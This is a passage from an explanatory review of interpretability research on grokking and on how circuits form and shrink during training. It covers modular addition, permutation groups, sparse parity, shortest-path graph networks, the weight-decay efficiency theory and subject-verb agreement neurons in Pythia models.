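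The number of frequencies a network needs also depends on the rule for updating its weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that learned addition modulo 31, where there are 15 possible frequencies. Networks trained with backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, and the Adam optimiser needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their test accuracy, while networks trained with a different learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3.

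Training can also simplify individual neurons without reducing the number of frequencies the network uses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 23, using every possible pair. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights.

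In grokking, the network trains on only some of the pairs, and He, Wang and colleagues describe its memorisation as a disturbed version of the same competition. Weight decay then removes noise and sharpens the waves in two further stages. On this account, the memorising and generalising circuits aren't entirely separate, because some of the generalising structure starts to form while the network is still memorising.

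### The same phases in other groups

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis to other groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, in which doing one operation and then another always has the same result as a single operation in the set. The network is given two rearrangements and has to predict the result of doing one after the other.

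In their account, the network represents each rearrangement $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$ and multiplies the matrices for the two inputs. It then scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

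Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases when they trained a network on the rearrangements of five objects. The network learned two sets of matrices, known as representations. By about epoch 250 it had learned the sign representation, which shows only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps and so rules out only half the candidate answers. The standard representation, which uses 4×4 matrices and can identify the answer, appeared around epoch 50,000. In the final network, 7 neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation and 2 were always off.

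Across 50 random seeds, networks most often used two representations but sometimes more, and which ones they used varied. They also often used the standard representation rather than a variant that multiplies it by the sign, even though Chughtai and colleagues report that the variant performs better for the same weight norm. Weight decay evidently doesn't guarantee the most efficient circuit, because it can only act on circuits that form during training.

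Researchers disagree about what these circuits compute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for rearrangements of five and six objects and interpreted the network as never multiplying matrices. They found that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a block of rearrangements with something in common, such as having a particular object in a particular position. For five objects, 25 tests of whether a given object is in a given position are enough to identify any rearrangement.

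The dispute affects the account of the algorithm more than the account of the three phases. The restricted and excluded losses require only that the generalising circuit's output lies in a known part of the logits, which could also be true of a circuit built from position tests. But Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had finished grokking, so their work doesn't show how the blocks form or what happens to the memorising circuit.

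### The parity of three hidden bits

In modular addition, the circuit became simpler in its frequencies but still used most of the neurons. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studies a task where the number of neurons in use falls sharply. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them, but the network isn't told which three. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and trains on 1,000 examples with weight decay. As in modular addition, the network fits the training examples long before it can handle new ones.

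To measure the circuit, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gives the same answer as the full network on every input tested. Its size fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. Over five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

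The test requires perfect agreement on the answers, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of percentage. However, it ranks neurons by weight size, which is a poor guide to which neurons matter early in training, when those that will survive have about the same average norm as the others. The early counts may therefore be too high. Merrill and colleagues also ran the final small set of neurons alone at earlier checkpoints. It matched the full network's answers only from around the time the network began to generalise, so that particular circuit was not already working unnoticed from the start.

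### Why eight neurons are enough, and four would do

Call the three relevant inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. They have eight possible combinations, and one neuron can detect each of them. For the combination $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$, the neuron computes

$$\sigma(s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + s_3x_3 - 1)$$

where $\sigma$ passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If all three inputs match, the sum is 3 and the neuron outputs 2. If one input is wrong, the sum drops to 1 and the output is 0, and more errors make it lower still. Exactly one neuron is therefore active for each input. Giving it an output weight of ½ if the product of its combination is 1, and −½ if it is −1, produces the right answer.

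A six-neuron network keeps the four detectors for combinations whose product is 1 and replaces the other four with two broader neurons, each of which responds to two of the combinations whose product is −1. Each broader neuron also responds to one combination whose product is 1, but the detector for that combination has a much larger output weight, so its contribution outweighs the broader neuron's.

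Four neurons are enough if the network first adds the three inputs, because the product depends only on their sum $X$. One neuron always outputs 1, and the output weights of the four, from left to right, are 1, 2, −1 and −1:

| Sum $X$ | Constant neuron | $\sigma(X-1)$ | $\sigma(X+1)$ | $\sigma(-X-1)$ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
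| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the product in every case. None of the five runs produced a circuit this small, so training made the circuit smaller, but not as small as possible.

One possible reason is that the smaller network has a slightly larger weight decay penalty. As with the balanced neurons discussed earlier, each neuron's penalty is the length of its input weights (including the constant term) times the size of its output weight. Each of the eight detectors has an input length of 2 and an output weight of ½, so their total penalty is 8. The total for the four-neuron network above is 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9.

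Merrill and colleagues suspect that the trained networks use some version of the six- and eight-neuron constructions, but they infer this only from the number of neurons, and a matching count doesn't prove which algorithm a network uses.

### Some neurons grow while the rest fade

Merrill and colleagues also tracked the norm of each neuron's weights. Shortly before the network generalised, the neurons that would form the new circuit began to grow rapidly, while the rest slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then died out. The network became sparser because a few neurons grew large enough to determine the answer by themselves, so a circuit can shrink even when some of its weights grow.

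The circuit that disappears can sometimes generalise a little as well as recall memorised answers. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition and on modular division. Before grokking, the division network got almost none of the unseen problems right, while the addition network did better than chance. Its accuracy matched the share of unseen sums it could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result among the training sums. It had apparently already learned that $a+b$ equals $b+a$.

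### Refining a circuit that already works

In networks trained on modular addition or parity, a generalising circuit replaces one that mostly fits the training examples. A circuit can also shrink through refinement, in which a circuit that already generalises later performs the same task with fewer components.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, found a clear case of refinement in a graph neural network. This kind of network works on points joined by links and repeatedly updates each point using information from its neighbours. Theirs learned to find the shortest distance from a starting point to points up to two links away. The standard method, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, updates each point's distance $d_v$ by the rule

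$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,(d_u + w_{u,v})$$

where $u$ runs over the neighbours of $v$ and $w_{u,v}$ is the length of the link between them. The network has two layers, one for each step of the algorithm. It trained on graphs with at most six points and was tested on graphs with up to 200. Training used both weight decay and an L1 penalty.

The network handled the large graphs after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as it had fitted the small ones. At that point He, Jenne and colleagues found a sufficient circuit with 73 of the network's 18,240 connections between neurons. The circuit had shrunk to 31 connections at epoch 2,000 and to 10 by epoch 3,000, with hardly any change in error. Earlier theoretical work had predicted a minimum of 10.

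These counts come from a gradient-based search, which may have missed a smaller circuit at epoch 1,000. But He, Jenne and colleagues also ran the final ten connections alone throughout training, and these did not generalise until about epoch 3,000. The full network was already performing well by then, so connections outside the final ten must have contributed to its performance.

A variant of the experiment shows what such work can look like. In this version a point did not count as its own neighbour, so the network had to learn for itself to compare a point's current distance with the best new one. It computed the smaller of the two numbers roughly as

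$$\min(x, y) = x - \sigma(x - y)$$

At epoch 10,000 the circuit had 20 connections, including some that took part in this calculation but later disappeared. The final circuit had 17 connections, which did not generalise on their own until around epoch 18,000. The network first spread one operation over more neurons than it needed, then concentrated it in fewer.

Unlike the parity networks, the main shortest-path network did reach the theoretical minimum. This is probably because each connection that He, Jenne and colleagues count in the circuit is a single weight, so the L1 penalty acts directly on what they count. L1 doesn't reliably lead to smaller circuits, though. When Nanda and colleagues used it instead of weight decay on modular addition, the network never grokked at any of the three strengths they tried. They suspect that L1 encourages the network to use few neurons, while the rotation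 algorithm needs its computation spread over many. The two experiments also used very different L1 coefficients, 1 to 100 for modular addition and 0.001 for shortest paths. Still, a penalty on individual weights seems most useful when the generalising solution needs few of them.

### Vestigial circuits

He, Jenne and colleagues contrast their result with vestigial circuits, which a network uses early in training but doesn't need later. The term comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each opening bracket to come before the closing bracket it pairs with, so it rejects ")(". Li and colleagues then tested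 the models on strings that only the counting rule accepts, none of which had appeared in training.

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. This shortcut would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in the training distribution, yet every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The models must have had another mechanism that overrode the shortcut on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay used the counting rule instead.

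Intermediate checkpoints support the idea that the shortcut is left over from a previous stage of training. Many one-layer models that ended up counting brackets had earlier matched the shortcut's accuracy on the new strings. At the checkpoints where Li and colleagues could examine individual answers, one-layer models with this accuracy almost always answered according to the first bracket.

Li and colleagues present the vestigial circuit as a hypothesis. They inferred it from the models' answers and did not identify or ablate the components responsible. Matching accuracy can also be misleading, since deeper models sometimes reached the same accuracy without using the shortcut. He, Jenne and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they describe this work as showing that vestigial circuits emerge.

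If the hypothesis is right, a network can have perfect accuracy on familiar data and still contain a circuit that affects its answers on unfamiliar data. A milder version of this occurs in modular addition during circuit formation, when the remains of memorisation disturb only the answers to unseen sums. In both cases, a circuit search using only familiar inputs could find the generalising circuit and miss the older one.

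Weight decay doesn't remove every unhelpful component. In the deeper bracket models, Li and colleagues found attention heads that track where the nesting rule is broken. One type was more common in models trained with weight decay, but models with such heads followed the nesting rule better when their attention was flattened. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

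### Telling replacement from refinement

Researchers can distinguish replacement from refinement by going back to an early checkpoint and removing the parts that later disappear. If the new circuit is already in place and the old one no longer helps, performance on unseen inputs should stay the same or improve. This happens in modular addition during circuit formation, when keeping only the key frequencies improves accuracy on unseen sums. If the extra parts still contribute, performance should fall, as it does when the shortest-path network is reduced to its final ten connections at epoch 1,000. Performance would also fall if a memorising circuit were removed before its replacement had formed, so the timing of the test matters.

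The shrinking set of agreement neurons in Pythia-1B looks more like refinement. The model already matched verbs to their subjects when the set was large, but the top-ranked neurons accounted for a much smaller share of this behaviour then than at the end of training. This suggests that many of the neurons that later dropped out had been contributing. A direct test would measure how much of the behaviour the final neurons could produce at the early checkpoint without the others.

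## Why weight decay favours the more efficient circuit

A network that has memorised the sums it was trained on already has a training loss close to zero, so it isn't obvious why a different circuit should take over. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to weight decay. In their theory, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both fit the training data, but the generalising one makes equally confident predictions with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it gradually shifts the network towards the generalising circuit.

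The theory has three premises. The task must allow both kinds of circuit. The generalising circuit must be more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for a given parameter norm. It must also take longer to learn, because otherwise the network would generalise straight away.

### Output per unit of norm

With weight decay written as a penalty, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

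where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, known as cross-entropy, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. Larger logits still lower the first term when every answer is right. With two possible answers, for example, doubling the right one's lead from 3 to 6 cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. But larger logits need larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where the two pressures balance, and a circuit that gets more output from the same norm settles at a higher output.

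A simple formula for circuit $i$, with norm $P_i$ and output $o_i$, is

$$o_i = e_i P_i^{\,k}$$

Here $e_i$ is the circuit's efficiency, and $k$ describes how fast its output grows when all its weights grow together. In a network with $k$ layers of weights, no bias terms and an activation function that scales with its input, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^k$. Unless $k$ is 1, the ratio of output to norm changes as the weights grow, so it is a poor measure of efficiency. Varma and colleagues instead compare the norms that two circuits need to produce the same output.

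The three premises are enough to produce grokking in a simulation that has two lookup tables instead of a neural network. One table is right on all inputs, while the other is right on the training inputs and confidently wrong on the rest. Gradient descent adjusts how strongly each table contributes, and stronger contributions need more norm. When the generalising table needed less norm than the other for the same contribution but was slower to learn, the test loss fell long after the training loss. When it needed more norm, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. The simulation assumes the premises, so it can't show that real networks satisfy them.

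### The critical dataset size

When the training set grows from 2,000 sums to 10,000, a circuit that adds numbers correctly needs no changes because it already gets the new sums right, whereas a memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new example. Extra data can't make the best classifier more efficient, because a more efficient classifier for the larger dataset would also have been the better choice for the smaller one.

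Let $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ be the norm a memorising circuit needs to produce logits of a given size on $D$ training examples, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ the norm the generalising circuit needs for the same logits. The critical dataset size is the point at which they are equal:

$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

Suppose each memorised example adds 1 to the squared norm, while the general rule adds 900 however many examples there are. The critical dataset size is then 900, above which the general rule adds less to the squared norm than memorising does.

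The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect this threshold, because doubling $\alpha$ doubles the penalty on both circuits. Strictly, this also requires both circuits to have the same $k$. Stronger decay leads to smaller logits, and if the two circuits' norms shrank at different rates, which circuit has the smaller penalty could change.

### Testing the theory on modular addition

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113, the same task as before. One was that memorising would become less efficient as the dataset grew, while generalising would stay equally efficient. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random answers. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and kept the runs in which the rotation algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset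 size, weight decay and random seed, then compared runs with similar logits. Only the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew.

The results varied a lot between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Random answers may also make memorising look less efficient than it is. With real sums, a network can store one answer for both $a+b$ and $b+a$, but it can't do this with random answers.

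Varma and colleagues also predicted what they call ungrokking: a network that has already generalised should lose that ability if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising is then more efficient. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on subsets, including some of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On small enough subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. As predicted, the change was sharp and happened at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, though the subset size at which it happened was independent of weight decay on most of them, not all.

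Ungrokking is the most informative of these results. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the only change was the removal of training examples. A theory that explains grokking only by the difficulty of finding a good representation does not explain why a network would lose one it has already found.

The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, in which a network trained near the critical dataset size ends up with a mixture of the two circuits and only middling test accuracy. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly semi-grokked, and one of them reached 83%. Other runs plateaued for a long time before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, then rose to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more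 efficient generalising circuit. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory also allows a network near the critical size to end up with only one of the circuits.

The critical dataset size also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that began with random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% with 800 to 1,000. The starting weights wouldn't matter if efficiency alone decided the outcome. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

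Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, use a similar term for a different threshold. They describe 25% of all pairs as the critical amount, below which a network trained from scratch cannot generalise. That is about 3,200 of the 12,769 pairs, but Varma and colleagues' network generalised from 1,532 after millions of epochs. The 25% figure seems to depend on how long researchers are willing to train as well as on which circuit is more efficient. Singh and colleagues also got a network to generalise from 20% of the pairs by training it to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus.

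### Whether the memorising circuit disappears completely

Weight decay may shrink the less efficient circuit without removing it. Suppose the generalising circuit has an efficiency of 2 and the memorising one an efficiency of 1, and that their outputs must sum to 10 at the smallest possible total of squared norms. If $k=1$, the total to minimise is

$$P_{\text{gen}}^2 + P_{\text{mem}}^2 = \left(\frac{o_{\text{gen}}}{2}\right)^2 + o_{\text{mem}}^2$$

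The weight-decay penalty is lowest when a small increase in output from either circuit would add the same amount to it, which means $o_{\text{gen}}/2 = 2\,o_{\text{mem}}$. The generalising circuit therefore produces four times as much output as the memorising one, or 8 of the 10. The memorising circuit still produces some output because the first small amount from any circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty.

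If $k=2$, the total is $o_{\text{gen}}/2 + o_{\text{mem}}$. Each unit of output from the generalising circuit adds half as much to the total as a unit from the memorising circuit, however much the generalising circuit already produces. The total is therefore smallest when the memorising circuit produces nothing. The balanced neurons discussed earlier are an example.

| $k$ | Generalising output | Memorising output | Total squared norm |
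|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 2.9 |

These splits agree with a theorem in the appendix to Varma and colleagues' paper. For circuits that give identical outputs on the training data, the theorem implies that

$$\frac{o_{\text{gen}}}{o_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{e_{\text{gen}}}{e_{\text{mem}}}\right)^{2/(2-k)} \quad \text{for } k<2$$

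and that only the most efficient circuit survives when $k$ is 2 or more. The theorem also covers other penalties. With an L1 penalty the threshold falls from 2 to 1, so the memorising circuit would disappear even at $k=1$. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that grokking does occur under L1, and also under a penalty that favours weight matrices of low rank.

The theorem identifies the split with the smallest norm but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. At $k=3$, a purely memorising network in the example has a squared norm of about 4.64. Shifting output to the generalising circuit first raises this to 5, when that circuit produces 2 of the 10 units of output, and then lowers it towards 2.9. Weight decay would therefore work against a small generalising circuit until something else had made it large enough.

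Real transformers don't have a single value of $k$, because their signals take several routes through different numbers of weight matrices. Most of these routes pass through at least two matrices, which suggests that only one circuit should remain. The mixtures of circuits seen in semi-grokking don't fit this prediction well. Either those runs hadn't reached the most efficient solution, or the assumption of separate circuits with identical training outputs is too simple.

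### A fast fit followed by a slow drift

The efficiency theory identifies the more efficient circuit but explains little about how a network reaches it or how long the change takes. More recent theory divides training into a fast phase, which fits the data, and a slow phase, in which weight decay moves the network along solutions with almost the same loss.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a model that has only two weights and predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its single training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Starting from $(-1, 1)$, the model quickly reaches about $(0, 2)$, where it outputs 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves it to about $(1, 1)$, which has the smallest norm of all the perfect fits and also happens to add correctly.

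The speed of the slow phase depends on how quickly the difference between the weights, $w_2 - w_1$, shrinks. The loss depends only on their sum, so its gradient changes both weights equally and can't affect the difference. Only weight decay shrinks the difference, which falls in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so halving $\lambda$ doubles the length of the slow phase.

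Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version for training in very small steps:

$$\dot{w} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w$$

Here $F$ is the loss without weight decay and $\dot{w}$ is the rate at which the weights change. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the network first behaves as if there were no weight decay and settles on a surface of solutions where the gradient of $F$ is zero. After a time of about $1/\lambda$, it starts to drift along this surface in the direction that reduces the norm of the weights fastest.

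The drift can make a solution structurally simpler as well as smaller in norm. In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20×20 table of numbers from half its entries. The full table had rank 3, meaning it was a sum of three simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The model soon fitted the visible entries using more patterns than necessary. During the slow phase, all but three of the patterns faded, and the model recovered the missing entries.

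The proof concerns only optimisation, so it doesn't imply that the solution with the smallest norm will generalise. The efficiency theory gives a reason to expect that it will on large datasets, but the proof doesn't cover the setting in which Varma and colleagues tested that theory. With cross-entropy loss and perfect training accuracy, larger logits always lower the loss, so without weight decay the weights would grow forever and never settle on a surface.

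For linear models, Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, works out which part of the drift affects test performance. Some changes to the weights alter the model's answers on the training data, and the loss corrects these quickly. Others alter no answers at all. The slow improvement comes only from changes that leave the training answers alone but alter the answers to new inputs, as the difference $w_2-w_1$ does in Musat's example. When $\lambda$ is small, the number of steps this takes is roughly

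$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\text{starting distance}}{\text{final distance}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the momentum, which controls how much of the previous step carries over into the next. This formula is for weight decay applied as an L2 penalty. If the decay acts directly on the weights, the factor $1-\beta$ disappears, so with a momentum of 0.9 the process takes ten times as long. In Kim's test on modular addition, the delay was almost exactly proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$. Kim notes that the theory doesn't explain how networks create new features or why test accuracy jumps so abruptly.

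Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, offer a mechanism for the new features. Weight decay stops a network from fitting its training targets exactly, even when every answer is right. For each component of the target, the share left unfitted after the fast phase is

$$\frac{k\lambda}{\Lambda + k\lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how easily small weight changes can alter the output in that direction, $k$ has the same meaning as before, and $\lambda$ is suitably scaled. With $k=2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the unfitted share is 2% when $\Lambda=1$ but 50% when $\Lambda=0.02$. The leftover error is therefore proportionally largest where the network's features are weakest, and it keeps strengthening the ones that the task needs. This last step relies on an approximation that follows one component at a time.

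Pracher and colleagues trained networks on modular addition at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When weight decay was weak, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. They point out that linear models with fixed features show the same relationship, so it doesn't prove that features are changing. By the same reasoning, it can't prove that one circuit is replacing another.

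Weight decay favours the efficient circuit only in a middle range of strengths. If it is too weak, it doesn't act in time, and if it is too strong, it prevents the circuit from forming. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs of modular addition at each of eight decay strengths. At 0.01 no network generalised within the training time. At 0.1 all ten did, after an average of 12,700 steps, and at 1.0 the average fell to 2,100. At 2.0 only three of the ten generalised, and at 5.0 none did.

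### Objections to the premises

The premise that generalising circuits are slower to learn than memorising ones depends on the size of the model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long they took to generalise, and how long the same models took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Small models generalised faster than they memorised and showed no delay in generalising, even though some had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger models memorised much faster, and grokking appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Varma and colleagues leave open why generalising circuits develop more slowly in their networks.

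Several objections to the efficiency premise concern the norm of the whole network. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) compared a sparse subnetwork, selected from a network that had already generalised, with dense networks scaled to the same initial norm. The sparse subnetwork generalised much faster, so total norm can't fully explain how quickly a network generalises. This is compatible with the efficiency theory, which is about how much output each circuit produces for its share of the norm.

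In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) separated total norm from efficiency more directly by rescaling a network's weights after every training step to hold the total norm constant. The network still generalised at every norm they tried near the usual value, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time this took. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm. Weight decay couldn't have driven the change in these runs, because the rescaling undid its uniform shrinking of the weights. The efficiency theory can still explain the result if the limit on the norm favours the efficient circuit instead. With a fixed norm, shifting weight to a more efficient circuit produces larger logits and so lowers the loss. Networks can also grok without any weight decay, which Varma and colleagues accept as a sign that their explanation is incomplete.

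A network's norm can also change without its function changing, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, makes this problem worse because it rescales activations to a standard size. Doubling the weights just before it has almost no effect on the output, so the norm of those weights is a poor measure of efficiency. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalisation altered the effect of holding the norm fixed.

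### Measuring the norm of one circuit

Testing the efficiency theory inside a single network requires a norm for each circuit, which is hard to define when circuits share weights. In the parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, the generalising circuit had its own neurons, so researchers could measure its norm by adding up the squared weights of those neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) found a similar but less complete separation in networks trained on modular addition data that included some wrong answers. Removing the neurons with the least regular wave patterns damaged memory of the wrong answers, while removing those with the most regular patterns damaged generalisation.

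In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The networks did poorly on new sums, but keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights raised test accuracy to nearly 100%. Keeping some whole neurons and removing others helped much less. The arithmetic rule and the memorised errors were therefore largely in the same neurons, at different frequencies.

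Splitting weights by frequency gives each part its own norm, because the squared norms of different frequencies add up to the total, but the parts' separate outputs don't necessarily add up to their combined output. Suppose a neuron that turns negative numbers into zero receives 3 from one part and −2 from the other. It outputs 1, but if the parts were run separately, it would output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The output of each part, and therefore its efficiency, depends on the other part.

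Varma and colleagues split the logits instead of the weights. They attribute the part that matches the rotation algorithm's wave pattern to that algorithm and the rest to memorisation. They warn that this overestimates the generalising circuit's contribution, because both circuits favour the same answers on the training data. Their main comparison avoids this problem by using separate networks that only memorise or only generalise, but the circuits in those networks may differ from the ones that compete within a single network.

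A more basic difficulty is that efficiency is less well defined in language models. In modular addition, either circuit can fit all the training data alone, so it makes sense to compare the norms they need to do so. Predicting text takes many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and none can fit the data alone. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this, but still expect efficiency to matter there.

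## How circuits change while a language model is pretrained

Researchers who study pretraining usually measure a circuit's size instead of its efficiency. They pick one behaviour, find its circuit at a series of checkpoints and count the components. The clearest shrinkage they have found is in the circuits that Pythia models use to match verbs to their subjects.

### Subject-verb agreement in 11 training runs

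Yao and colleagues followed one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Their test sentences put a phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", and come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A model gets a pair right only if it gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in both sentences. At step 512, the models gave singular verbs a higher probability whatever the subject, and all got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B got 99.0% right and the median Pythia-410M run got 96.9%.

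Accuracy then fell slightly, to 94.8% for Pythia-1B and a median of 91.7% for Pythia-410M. The mistakes at the last checkpoint were in sentences where the nearest noun differed in number from the subject.

To track the mechanism, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject word and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement. The sizes of these sets were:

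| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
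| 410M, seed 6 | 569 | 198 | 109 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 410M, seed 7 | 473 | 90 | 29 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 8 | 467 | 114 | 42 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |

All 11 sets were smaller at the end of training than at step 2,000. Most of the decrease came early. By step 18,000, an eighth of the way through training, nine of the 11 sets had 29 neurons or fewer, though Yao and colleagues describe the size as levelling off about halfway through.

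The runs differ more later in training. Six ended at or near their lowest count, while the other five ended well above it. Two of those five, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in training loss. The other three did not, yet the sets for seeds 2 and 9 more than doubled from their lowest points. Yao and colleagues suggest that unstable estimates may explain some of the increases. They interpolate the counts between powers of two, so a change from 14 to 15 means little, but a rise from 23 to 48 is harder to dismiss as noise. The general decline also appears at the other thresholds.

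The shrinking sets mostly kept neurons already in use. In Pythia-1B, 18 of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were still in the final set of 31. In the typical Pythia-410M run, 85% of the neurons in the smallest set belonged to every set found after step 8,000. This would be expected if training was refining a circuit that already worked. The sets changed more early in training. In seed 5, for example, fewer than half of the 319 neurons in the set at step 5,000 had been in the set of 477 at step 2,000.

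### Circuits that grew back after a loss spike

The loss spikes disrupted circuits that had already become small. In seed 3, the spike came around step 83,000. The model could still match verbs to subjects, but the set of neurons responsible for this grew sharply and then shrank again, to 30 by the end of training. None of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 were among those 30, so the model had learned a new mechanism.

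Seed 4 had its spike around step 123,000 and lost much of its ability to match verbs to subjects. It relearned the skill in the remaining 20,000 steps but finished with 255 neurons, only one of which came from its earlier set of 35. Yao and colleagues conclude that training ended before the new circuit could shrink. That is plausible, since this run had also been slow to shrink its first circuit, which still needed 160 neurons at step 18,000.

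In both runs, the replacement circuit was large when it formed, even though a small one had existed before. Yao and colleagues see this as a sign of general pressure towards smaller circuits once a model has learned agreement. Seed 3 is stronger evidence for this than seed 4, because its new circuit had time to shrink.

### The route from subject to verb

The neurons at the subject word are only the start of the mechanism. An attention head then has to carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues scored every head by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer did most of this work early in training, and a head two layers below later took over:

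| Head (layers numbered from 0) | Step 2,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 7 | 49% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 31% | 18% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Layer 13, head 7 | under 4% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

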